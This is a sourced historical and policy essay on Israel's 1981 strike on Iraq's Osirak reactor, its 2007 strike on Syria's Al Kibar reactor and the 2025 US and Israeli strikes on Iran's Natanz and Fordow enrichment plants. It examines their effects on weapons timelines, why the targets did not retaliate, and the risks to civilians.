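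The raid also left Iraq's bomb-grade uranium intact. Inspectors who visited in November 1981 found all 39 French fuel assemblies, containing about 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Gruemm's article. Thirty-eight of them were in the pool of the smaller reactor, which the Israeli pilots had not bombed.

Iraq did not immediately give up on reactors either. According to a British telegram summarized in Nonproarchive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023), it was still discussing a replacement with France that winter, and the French ambassador in Baghdad blamed the slow progress on Iraqi uncertainty about the site and the fuel. France eventually declined to rebuild Osirak. In 1985 Iraq started Project 182, a plan for a secret plutonium reactor that would have reused pumps and other parts from the wreck. The project never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq had largely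 abandoned it by 1988.

This history suggests that the bombing led to enrichment less directly than is usually said. *Osirak Revisited* (Lewis, 2005) quotes the Duelfer Report, the American investigation of Iraq's weapons programs after the 2003 invasion. The report dated Iraq's more secretive enrichment effort to the mid-1980s and attributed it to both the raid and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor. If France had supplied a second Osirak, Iraq might have pursued enrichment less intensely.

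Iraq tried several ways to enrich uranium, including gas centrifuges, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic isotope separation. Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more sharply than the uranium-238 atoms, so they can be collected separately. Iraq had bought Osirak nearly complete, with foreign engineers to install it, but it had to piece these enrichment methods together from its own research and imported parts.

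The KGB, the Soviet security service, taught Iraq how to disguise industrial plants, scatter them and hide their heat from reconnaissance. It also taught the Iraqis to design walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the structure standing, so they could rebuild quickly. Shyam Bhatia and Daniel McGrory's book *Brighter than the Baghdad Sun* argues that Saddam learned from the raid to divide the work among hundreds of research units and hide it, underground if possible, according to a review in The Washington Times (2000).

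For several years the program accomplished little. Braut-Hegghammer describes the confusion in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016). In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, and nobody wanted to tell him. They eventually blamed another agency, run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the whole program. Kamil ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere, and the work began to advance.

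### How much did the program grow?

Many accounts say that after the raid Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter repeats these figures, citing Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Hamza. The interview aired on CNN's debate program *Crossfire* six weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, and the rushed transcript is titled *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003).

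Hamza did give those numbers, but didn't say when the program reached 7,000 people, and he seems to have meant total investment rather than annual budgets. He also argued in the same broadcast for a war to remove Saddam. According to Reiter, Kamil called Hamza a "professional liar," and David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza, came to think he exaggerated his experiences.

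Other estimates are lower but still point to enormous growth. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* says that Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's figure of 5,000 staff for the secret program. Khadduri remembered "unlimited resources." The expansion is therefore well supported, but the popular figures are too uncertain to establish its size.

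### How close was Iraq in 1991?

By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more, and a plan to build 1,000 in secret. Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994. He expected Iraq to have enough material for one bomb by then and to produce about 10 kilograms of enriched uranium a year afterward. Albright estimated that the centrifuges and the electromagnetic program together would have produced enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

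Then Iraq invaded Kuwait and started a crash program to make a single bomb sooner. It planned to use the French fuel that had survived the Israeli raid. It also had some 14 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80%. Its old Soviet reactor ran partly on fuel of that grade, as the IAEA's director general had told the UN Security Council in 1981. About 50 centrifuges would raise this material to 93%. Before any losses in processing, the two stocks would have contained:

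(14 kg × 0.80) + (12 kg × 0.93) ≈ 22.4 kg of uranium-235

That is slightly less than the 25 kilograms the IAEA uses as a rule of thumb for one bomb, so Iraq might have had just enough. Some UN inspectors thought it could have assembled a device by mid-1991, and Brookings' *Saddam's Bomb* describes Iraq as perhaps only months from a bomb at the time of the war.

Reiter thinks Iraq's bomb was further off. Iraq had not built the 50 centrifuges or mastered production of the uranium gas that feeds them. Its scientists were still working on the explosive charges that would compress the core and the device that would start the chain reaction, and they would also have had to make the bomb small enough to deliver. Kamil told Saddam in the fall of 1990 that Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb, but Braut-Hegghammer says this was untrue. She believes Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in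 the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

### The case that the raid worked

The raid can be defended even if it only delayed Iraq's program. Kenneth Pollack, who served on the US National Security Council, argued that it delayed Saddam just long enough. Saddam had no bomb during his war with Iran or when he invaded Kuwait, and the sanctions and inspections after 1991 kept him from getting one later. Delay can be very valuable even if the government that gains it can't predict what will happen in the meantime. Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later.

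In Tamsett's more technical version of the argument, Israel pushed Iraq from plutonium to enrichment by destroying Osirak, and Iraq never overcame the supply, scientific and engineering problems it then faced. Enrichment also used resources that Iraq might have spent on secret plutonium reactors. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was slower. The captured records suggest that Saddam would have kept looking for a way to get a bomb.

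Critics of the raid cite Hamza's growth figures, but in the same CNN interview he also made a claim that supports its defenders: Iraq would have had a nuclear weapon by 1990 if Israel had not attacked. However, he also said that Iraq would have found it difficult to cheat at Osirak and that the reactor's output would have been much lower than Israel feared.

Reiter answers that plutonium from Osirak would not have solved Iraq's bomb design problems, which remained in 1991 despite a much larger staff. He also doubts that Iraq would have finished a secret reactor by then. Iraq began Project 182 only after losing Osirak, and had counted on salvaging parts from the wreck. If he is right, Iraq would have entered the Gulf War without a bomb even if Israel had not attacked, and Pollack gives the raid too much credit.

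### Intent, effort and date

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, sees no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq's weapons program and thinks the raid may have accelerated it, according to RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012). The evidence is quite different depending on whether "accelerated" means that Saddam wanted a bomb more, that Iraq worked harder on one, or that Iraq would have finished one sooner.

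Saddam already wanted a bomb before the raid, but the attack probably made his desire for one more urgent. His reported words to Jafar fit that reading, though they come from memoirs written long afterward. The war with Iran, which began nine months before the raid, gave him another reason to want a bomb.

The evidence that Iraq worked harder on a bomb is much stronger. After June 1981 Iraq organized a secret weapons program and eventually gave it thousands of people and a great deal of money. Iraq might have done some of this anyway, especially as the war with Iran dragged on, but several Iraqi scientists dated the change to the raid. *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011) notes that Braut-Hegghammer considered this increased effort the raid's most important consequence.

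The raid's effect on when Iraq would have had a bomb is uncertain. Donnelly estimated that an ordinarily run reactor would take 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium for a first bomb. If the reactor had started at the end of 1981, that would have been between 1991 and 2011. The secret enrichment program was on course to produce a bomb in the mid-1990s, toward the early end of that range. By this comparison, the raid probably did not delay an Iraqi bomb and may have brought one closer.

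If Iraq would have started a secret program in the early 1980s anyway, however, the raid may have delayed its bomb by several years, because without the raid Iraq could have trained its staff at Osirak while building a hidden reactor. Brands and Palkki also think the raid set Iraq back by several years. But Barak's estimate of 15 years is very hard to defend. Unless he was also counting the effects of the Gulf War, it implies that Iraq would have had a bomb around 1980, before Osirak was finished.

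The raid made Iraq's progress harder for outsiders to see. Braut-Hegghammer warns that bombing a nuclear site can give other countries a false sense of security while the work moves underground. The biggest shock for inspectors who entered Iraq after the Gulf War was the size of its electromagnetic enrichment program, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Jeffrey Lewis wrote that he would rather have faced a plutonium reactor under safeguards than a secret enrichment program. Reiter rates the coalition's air attacks on Iraq's nuclear sites during the Gulf War as much less successful than the Osirak raid.

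## Why did Israel's 2007 strike on Al Kibar draw no retaliation?

Unlike Iraq, which bought its reactor openly and let inspectors in, Syria built one secretly in a canyon near the Euphrates River and never declared it to the IAEA. Israeli jets destroyed it shortly after midnight on September 6, 2007. Israel kept quiet about the strike, Syria denied that it had lost a reactor, and the two countries did not go to war.

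Al Kibar was in Deir ez-Zor, a thinly populated desert province. The nearest city, with roughly 200,000 people, was about 50 kilometers downriver. Osirak was much closer to Baghdad, a far larger city.

### How the reactor came to light

The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) gave the fullest public description of the reactor, seven months after the raid. The reactor used graphite to slow neutrons and carbon dioxide to remove heat, and it closely resembled North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. No power lines ran from the building, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research.

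This design was much better than Osirak's for making plutonium. It runs on natural uranium, so Syria would not have needed to add a blanket of extra uranium or buy enriched fuel from a supplier like France. NTI, a nonprofit that tracks nuclear programs, puts the Yongbyon reactor's heat output at 25 megawatts. A reactor of this kind makes very roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt per day. If Syria had run a similar one for 300 days a year, it would have made:

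25 megawatts × 300 days × 0.9 grams ≈ 6.8 kilograms a year

That is a little less than the 8 kilograms of plutonium the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, said the reactor could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

American intelligence agencies dated nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea to about 1997. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere in Deir ez-Zor, and analysts searching satellite images found a large building under construction near the river. They couldn't tell what it was for. Syria had surrounded the reactor hall with thin walls and a false roof to disguise its shape, and an earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor.

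In the spring of 2007, the Americans obtained dozens of photographs taken inside and outside the building, some from before the false walls went up. Officials would not say where the pictures came from. According to press accounts, Mossad agents copied them from a Syrian nuclear official's computer, though the accounts differ on whether this happened in London or Vienna.

The empty desert helped Syria hide the reactor, which had no visible defenses. Al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026) reports that President Bashar al-Assad later told the BBC the site lacked "protection, any air defence." He offered this as a sign that the building was harmless, but outside experts suggested that Syria had left out air defenses because they would have drawn attention.

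### Why Bush refused

Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, took the evidence to the White House that spring. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert wanted the United States to destroy the reactor. In his memoir *Decision Points*, President George W. Bush recalls Olmert telling him, "George, I'm asking you to bomb the compound."

According to *A Surprise Out of Zion?* (Bass, 2015), a RAND study of when Israel warns Washington before it attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney agreed with Olmert that the United States should strike the reactor. National Security Adviser Stephen Hadley, Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice disagreed. Cheney thought an American strike would restore U.S. deterrence and show that the country was serious about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He writes in his memoir that when Bush asked whether anyone else in the room agreed with the vice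 president, nobody raised a hand.

Much of the argument was about what the intelligence showed. At the 2008 briefing, officials listed the four conclusions they had given Bush and how much evidence supported each at the time of the raid:

| Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium |
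| The reactor was meant to supply a weapons program | Low |

The last rating was "low" because the officials had little direct evidence. They believed that the reactor was for weapons, because they could think of no other use for it. But to make a bomb Syria would also have needed a weapon design and a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and they had found neither.

Bush writes that he told Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless U.S. intelligence agencies were willing to say it had a weapons program. He had also concluded that bombing Syria without warning or a public justification would cause a severe backlash. The United States had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that did not exist. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) argues that the administration's misuse of intelligence before that war left the agencies unwilling to support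 another military operation based mainly on their estimates.

The journalist Bob Woodward later cited the episode as evidence that Cheney had learned nothing from Iraq. *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, 2011), written by three officials who had taken part in the discussions, called this account revisionist and misleading. Cheney was right that the building was a reactor, but Bush doubted whether a reactor alone, with no sign of the rest of a bomb program, justified an attack.

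Rice proposed telling the IAEA, demanding immediate inspections and a halt to construction, and going to the UN Security Council if Syria refused. Bush chose her approach, backed by the threat of force, and told Olmert on July 13. Olmert answered that this was unacceptable to Israel. Elliott Abrams, then Bush's deputy national security adviser for the Middle East, recalled in an interview summarized by Daily Alert that both sides understood Israel "would let us know afterward."

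The administration later said that Israel had not asked for a green light and that Bush had not given one. But Gates wrote in his memoir *Duty* that Bush had given Israel a green light by failing to give it a red one.

President Bush declined to bomb Al Kibar even though it was far from any city, held no fuel and had no air defenses of its own. His objections concerned evidence, legitimacy and the risk of war. The reactor's isolation removed another possible objection, and in these accounts nobody in Washington opposed a strike because it might kill Syrians living nearby.

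### The river and the deadline

As in 1981, Israel was trying to strike a reactor before it started up. This time the worry was that an attack after Syria loaded the fuel could have spread radioactive material into the Euphrates, according to the Hudson Institute's review of *Shadow Strike*, a book on the raid by the Israeli journalist Yaakov Katz. The river flows past the city of Deir ez-Zor and into Iraq, where people use it for drinking and irrigation. The reactor's distance from towns therefore might not have protected people from the effects of an attack.

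This fear had a somewhat better physical basis than Begin's warning about Baghdad. Osirak's small core sat in a pool of water, while a reactor like the one at Al Kibar holds tens of tonnes of uranium inside a large stack of graphite, which can burn. In 1957, a fire in a graphite reactor at Windscale in England released enough radioactive iodine that authorities discarded the milk from about 500 square kilometers of farmland.

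But the danger would have built up gradually. At its full power of 25 megawatts, the reactor would have split about 26 grams of uranium a day, so it would have taken about three months to accumulate the 2.4 kilograms of fission products that Donnelly assumed for Osirak's core. An attack in the first week of operation would have risked much less contamination than one a year later, although Israel would still have had to explain why it had bombed a running reactor.

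Syria seems to have been close to starting the reactor. By early August 2007, workers had finished the pump house and pipeline that would bring cooling water from the river. American officials saw no external work left to do and thought the reactor could start at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely. Abrams had judged in May that it was a few months from being hot, according to a Daily Alert summary of his article in *Commentary*.

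Olmert also had to worry about a leak. If Assad learned that Israel had found the reactor, he could bring in air defenses or hurry to load the fuel. Abrams recalled that Assad might also have put a kindergarten next to the reactor, a possibility that counted against Rice's plan. An owner can move civilians to a remote site, and a public ultimatum would have given Assad time to do so.

### A small raid and a long silence

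Hayden feared that bombing Al Kibar would start a full-scale war, but Dagan was sure that Assad would not respond as long as Israel struck covertly and did not boast about it. David Makovsky, who interviewed many of the officials involved for a 2012 article in *The New Yorker*, reported that Israeli planners wanted a raid small enough for Assad to deny. Israel sent eight fighter jets. A larger operation against Syrian air bases and missile sites might have protected the pilots better, but it would have been hard for Assad to deny.

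According to Katz's *Book excerpt*, Olmert told Cheney before the raid that the United States could decide whether to take responsibility if it bombed the reactor, but should stay quiet if Israel did. After the raid, Bush suggested keeping the secret for a while and then revealing it to isolate Syria. Olmert asked for total secrecy instead, to avoid anything that might force Assad to retaliate.

Olmert also telephoned the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and asked him to tell Damascus that Israel would not tolerate another reactor but planned no further attacks, and that it would not publicize the strike if Assad didn't either. Israel's military censor barred the country's newspapers from publishing their own reporting on the strike.

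Assad accepted the offer in practice. Syria's news agency said that Israeli planes had dropped some munitions and left without causing damage. Assad later admitted that they had hit a building, which he described as military and unfinished. Meanwhile, Syrian crews covered the wreckage with tarpaulins, worked on it at night, blew up what remained on October 10 and buried the site by the end of the month.

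The Jerusalem Post's *An attack on a Syrian reactor* says Assad's denial that the reactor existed left him unable to avenge it. World Politics Review's *The Lessons of Israel's 2007 Strike on a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor* credits Israeli politicians with preventing a larger conflict by not humiliating him. American officials evidently agreed, telling reporters in April 2008 that they had kept quiet for seven months because public confirmation would have put Syria under great pressure to retaliate. Members of Congress complained of a "veil of secrecy," according to The Washington Times (2008).

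The secret was not well kept, however. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, said on television within two weeks of the strike that he had backed it. In mid-October, *The New York Times* reported that the target had been a partly built reactor. Assad must have known that much of the world suspected the truth. Israel's silence could still have helped him, because he could dismiss a newspaper story more easily than a public claim of victory by Israel's prime minister.

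After the United States published its photographs in April 2008, Syria again denied everything and still did not retaliate. It also did not retaliate when Israel formally acknowledged the raid in 2018, but by then Syria was fighting a civil war. Silence therefore probably mattered most in the first weeks, when tempers were high and either army might have misread the other's movements.

Syria's military weakness is another explanation. Its air force was no match for Israel's, and Israeli jets had just crossed much of the country unharmed. But according to a leaked diplomatic cable, Syria put long-range missiles with chemical warheads on high alert after the raid, which suggests that Assad at least prepared for a war. He also had reason to avoid a public quarrel, because Syria belonged to the NPT, and the more loudly he complained, the harder it would have been to keep inspectors away from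 the site.

Israel's silence may not fully explain why Syria didn't retaliate. Begin boasted about bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq didn't retaliate either, although it was already at war with Iran. Syria was freer to respond in 2007, so Israel had more reason to make it easy for Assad not to. Silence probably lowered the risk of war, but this depended on Assad's wish to hide the reactor as well as Olmert's wish to hide the raid.

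### Few witnesses and few known dead

The death toll at Al Kibar is unknown. In April 2008, the Japanese broadcaster NHK reported that ten North Koreans might have been among the dead. Neither Syria nor North Korea has confirmed this. Assad told the BBC that the building was under construction and had "no people in it," but he lied in describing what the building was. American officials said North Korean advisers probably helped Syria assess the damage afterward.

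The site's remoteness probably made denial easier. If Israel had bombed a city, thousands of people would have heard the blasts and many would have known the wounded or the dead, so Assad could not have said that the bombs hit an empty building. At Al Kibar, the government could keep journalists out and remove the wreckage before inspectors arrived. Isolation may therefore have encouraged Syrian restraint after the raid, as well as lowering the harm that Israel expected beforehand.

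That the site's isolation helped prevent retaliation is an inference. The officials who explained the lack of retaliation credited silence and secrecy, and isolation was not the only reason for the low toll. The raid came around midnight, when few builders are at work, and the reactor held no fuel. If the same building had stood on the edge of Deir ez-Zor, it might also have been nearly empty at that hour, but far more people would have known that Israel had bombed it.

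### A quiet reaction abroad

The UN Security Council condemned Israel within two weeks of its 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, but it did not meet over the 2007 strike. Syria sent the UN a letter complaining about a breach of its airspace but did not ask for a meeting, and no other Arab government formally commented. North Korea condemned the attack. Turkey protested about fuel tanks that Israeli jets had dropped on its territory, and Olmert apologized for any violation of Turkish airspace.

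The United States did not punish Israel either. Bass attributes the mild American reaction largely to the months of consultation before the strike. Olmert had told Bush what Israel knew and made it fairly clear that he would act, whereas Begin had surprised the Reagan administration in 1981.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, was one of the few prominent critics of the strike. He objected that bombing a site before investigating it undermined the inspection system. When the Americans shared their intelligence in 2008, he promised to investigate it. VOA reported that he also reminded Syria that it had been obliged to report the reactor when planning it.

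### What the inspectors found

Syria had cleared the site by the time the IAEA first visited in June 2008. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli missiles. Syria then refused further visits. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Its board declared Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

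The investigation stalled until the last months of Assad's rule. In 2024 he allowed IAEA inspectors to take samples at three related locations. Samples from one location contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with an early step in making reactor fuel (Arms Control Association, 2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, gave the agency unrestricted access in June 2025.

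In July 2026, Syria's new government told the IAEA about an undeclared site. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, visited in August and said inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes was in fuel rods made in Syria (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes of fuel, so Syria had roughly enough for a first load, although it is unclear how many of the rods were ready when Israel attacked.

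Excavation at Al Kibar also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that Grossi said the reactor had been "almost completed" and was very efficient at making material for weapons. On September 9 the IAEA's board agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in breach of its obligations.

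These findings support the American and Israeli account of the reactor and fill one large gap in it, the source of the fuel. Reporters had asked about this at the 2008 briefing, and officials offered no answer. The question of plutonium extraction is less settled. The IAEA's report referred to "planned reprocessing activities," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, said information about the reprocessing project and North Korea's role was still missing. In *Syria*, Britain's representative, Farrey (2026), asked for more information on the origin of the uranium.

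Rice's plan might have answered some of these questions in 2007, before Israel destroyed the reactor, but it might also have given Assad time to start the reactor.

### Why Syria did not rebuild

Israel destroyed the reactor but not the fuel. According to Reuters' *IAEA to visit Syria after US-brokered deal to remove nuclear material* (2026), several research and storage facilities also survived, although officials believed most of them saw little activity. One was a storage site called Site 99, which may be where inspectors found the uranium, according to ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026). Israel bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell and threatened to strike again if the material stayed. Syria has since said it will keep the uranium under IAEA supervision.

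There is no public evidence that Syria tried to build another reactor. Civil war can explain this only from 2011 onward. In the three and a half years before that, Assad controlled the country, had uranium and may have had finished fuel. His most important loss was the reactor itself, which Syria probably could not rebuild alone. North Korea was the only country to have built a reactor of this type in the previous 35 years, and after the raid both countries were watched much more closely. Iraq, by contrast, had thousands of its own scientists and engineers to put to work on enrichment.

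In August 2008, a sniper killed Muhammad Suleiman, an Assad aide widely thought to have overseen the Al Kibar project. A leaked American intelligence document attributed the killing to Israeli naval commandos.

The strike therefore probably stopped the program for those first years, though Syria's dependence on North Korea contributed a good deal. The war then made a new attempt very unlikely. Inspectors had almost no access for most of that time, so until recently the lack of evidence for a second reactor meant little. It means more now that a cooperative government has opened its sites, although some records and people may be gone.

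Defenders of the raid often point out that the jihadist group Islamic State captured the area in 2014. Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel's 2007 Bombing of the Syrian Nuclear* (2018) notes that the reactor stood in what became the group's heartland. Even if the group could not have made a bomb, its fighters could have wrecked a working reactor or scattered its spent fuel. But nobody in 2007 could have known that Islamic State would take the area, and if the reactor had started on time, Assad might have extracted plutonium and moved it elsewhere long before the fighters arrived.

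## How did distance and depth shape the 2025 strikes on Natanz and Fordow?

In June 2025, the depth of Iran's two main enrichment plants shaped the strikes more than their distance from people did. The larger plant lies under several meters of earth and concrete in open desert near the town of Natanz, about 320 kilometers south of Tehran. The smaller one, Fordow, is deep inside a mountain outside Qom, a city of about 1.2 million people. Israel bombed Natanz on the first day of its attack, but only the United States had a bomb that might reach the halls at Fordow.

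### Two plants built to survive bombing

Iran started building Natanz in about 2000 and kept it secret until 2002. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Natanz Facility* (2003), the complex covered nearly 100,000 square meters, including about 60,000 in its two largest buildings, both underground. In December 2002, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said Iran "clearly intended to harden and bury that facility."

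Natanz is about 40 kilometers from the nearest large city, Kashan, but its centrifuge halls are fairly shallow. JNS's *Tunnel Complex at Natanz Nuclear Facility in Iran 'Deeper Than Expected'* (2022) cites an estimate that they are 8 meters below ground. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, put them at 10 to 20 meters, with rock or soil making up much of the cover. It also cited leaked American estimates from 1999 that existing bombs could threaten targets under as much as 6 meters of concrete. Iran also seems to have doubted that the halls were deep enough, because by 2007 it was digging tunnels into a nearby mountain.

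In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA about Fordow, days before Western leaders revealed the plant to the public. Iran explained its choice of site in a letter that October, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) quotes. Iran wrote that threats of attack had grown and that Natanz was among the threatened targets, so it wanted a "contingency enrichment plant" that would keep working if Natanz were bombed.

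Iran had an obvious reason to call Fordow defensive after it was caught building the plant in secret, and the IAEA doubted parts of its account. Iran said it had allocated the site to its atomic energy agency in the second half of 2007, but satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The Washington think tank FDD (2019) matched the tunnels to diagrams of an earlier project, Al Ghadir, found in the nuclear archive that Israel had stolen from Tehran. Whatever Iran first meant to do there, it put the plant under a mountain to protect it from bombs. Analysts usually estimate that the halls are 80 to 90 meters underground.

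Fordow is not especially remote. The IAEA placed it about 20 kilometers north of Qom, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Waiting for Answers on Fordo* quotes an estimate that put it about 32 kilometers to the northeast, on a former Revolutionary Guards missile site. Osirak was not much closer to Baghdad than Fordow is to Qom. Iran apparently chose Fordow for its rock and existing tunnels, which protected the centrifuges. The choice also kept civilians away, because few people live on a mountain that houses a military base.

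This protection limited Fordow's size. Iran planned to install about 3,000 centrifuges there, when Natanz already had nearly 8,700. Even so, by 2025 Fordow had become Iran's main site for enriching uranium to 60%, most of the way to weapons-grade.

### Israel attacks first

Israel had considered bombing Iran's nuclear sites for decades. The sites had not moved, so their isolation can't explain why Israel attacked in 2025. *Killing the 'brain trust'*, a Washington Post investigation (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026), describes how the obstacles to an attack had been reduced. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia Iran relied on to retaliate, and had destroyed advanced air defenses in Iran. Syria's Assad regime, an Iranian ally, had collapsed. An Israeli air force general who helped plan the attack said the plans "became very concrete" after Hezbollah's defeat and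 Assad's fall.

Neither the CIA nor the Mossad believed that Iran had started building a bomb. The CIA thought Iran could make a crude one in about six months if its supreme leader gave the order, and Israeli analysts were not sure they would notice in time. So by the usual definition the attack was preventive, although Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the threat as immediate.

The first wave of Israeli jets struck at about 3 a.m. on June 13, and there had reportedly been five waves by 6:25, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026). The strikes hit military leaders, air defenses and missile forces as well as nuclear sites. At Natanz, they destroyed a smaller above-ground enrichment plant and the site's electrical substation, main power building and backup generators. A sudden loss of power can wreck centrifuges because they spin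 so fast. Satellite images later showed direct hits on the underground halls, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025).

Over the next week Israel widened the attack. It damaged four buildings at the nuclear complex on the outskirts of Isfahan, a city of about two million, and on June 18 it hit centrifuge workshops in Tehran and Karaj. On June 19 it bombed and destroyed an unfinished reactor at Khondab, near Arak, which contained no nuclear material. The reactors Israel had destroyed in Iraq and Syria had not been fueled either.

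Fordow was still intact after a week of Israeli air superiority. Grossi told the UN Security Council on June 20 that the IAEA knew of no damage at the plant, which Iran had built to withstand an air campaign (*IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, 2025).

### The bomb that only America had

In early 2025 Netanyahu showed President Trump four versions of an attack on Iran, ranging from Israel acting alone to the United States taking the lead. In mid-April Trump gave Iran 60 days to agree to a nuclear deal. Israel attacked the day after the deadline passed. On June 15, according to Mekhennet and colleagues, the administration secretly sent Iran a last offer to lift all sanctions if Iran stopped supporting groups such as Hezbollah and replaced Fordow, and any other working enrichment plant, with facilities that did not enrich. A senior diplomat involved in the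 process said that Iran rejected the offer and that Trump then authorized the U.S. strikes.

Trump's decision mattered so much because Israel had neither the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound (13.6-tonne) bomb, nor an aircraft that could carry it. The bomb can burrow through at least 200 feet (60 meters) of earth before exploding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023).

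Lopez (2025), in *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*, a Pentagon news story, recounts how two officers at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which specializes in underground targets, studied Fordow for 15 years. They realized early on that no American weapon could destroy what was inside, and worked with industry to develop one that could. This account simplifies the history somewhat, because engineers had tested an early version of the weapon, the GBU-57, in 2007, before the officers first saw pictures of Fordow. But the plant clearly shaped the later work, which included hundreds of tests.

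General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the official figures the morning after the attack in *Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* (Caine, 2025). He said that seven B-2 bombers had flown for 18 hours from the United States and dropped 14 GBU-57s, the first ever used in combat. A submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan. More than 125 aircraft took part, including decoys, fighters and tankers, and American forces used about 75 guided weapons in all. The strikes lasted from about 2:10 to 2:35 a.m. Iranian time on June 22.

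Twelve of the 14 big bombs fell on Fordow and two on Natanz, according to Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026), an American television documentary. Israel struck Fordow again a day later, hitting its access roads and one of its entrances. A ceasefire ended the war on June 24.

Fordow's depth thus delayed an attack for nine days and gave the United States a say in whether it happened, but did not prevent a severe bombing. Iran had already started building a deeper tunnel complex under Pickaxe Mountain, just south of Natanz, which it said was for assembling centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* found no visible sign of an attack on the complex that June.

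### What American leaders said about civilians

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters that the operation "did not target Iranian troops or the Iranian people," according to OPB's *Pentagon says Iranian nuclear capabilities are 'devastated' after U.S. strikes* (2025). He was describing the attack's limited purpose, and said in the same briefing that it was not an attempt to overthrow Iran's government. Caine called the safety of American service members and civilians the military's highest priority, but he was talking about possible Iranian retaliation and did not discuss contamination or the people living near the sites.

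Begin, by contrast, made fallout over Baghdad the center of his public case in 1981. The American officials didn't have to justify striking before a reactor started up, and they may have thought the risk to civilians too small to need explaining. Their public statements are therefore weak evidence of how much Fordow's location mattered to the decision. The statements don't show that Trump or his advisers considered its distance from Qom, though planners may have in private.

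### Why the contamination stayed local

An enrichment plant does not run a chain reaction, so it does not accumulate the fission products that make a hot reactor dangerous. Uranium is only weakly radioactive. Gram for gram, iodine-131, one of the main hazards in a reactor accident, is billions of times more radioactive than uranium enriched to 60%. Uranium emits mostly alpha particles, which cannot get through skin. It is dangerous if inhaled or swallowed, and a respirator greatly reduces that risk.

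The more immediate danger is the chemical one, from uranium hexafluoride reacting with moisture in the air:

UF₆ + 2 H₂O → UO₂F₂ + 4 HF

Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form uranyl fluoride, a toxic solid that tends to settle nearby, and hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive gas that burns the eyes and lungs but thins out as it spreads. In 1986 an overfilled cylinder burst at a uranium plant in Gore, Oklahoma, and released about 13 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. The fumes killed one worker and sent others to the hospital. A similar release in Iran could have killed people at the plant or just downwind, but not across Qom or Kashan.

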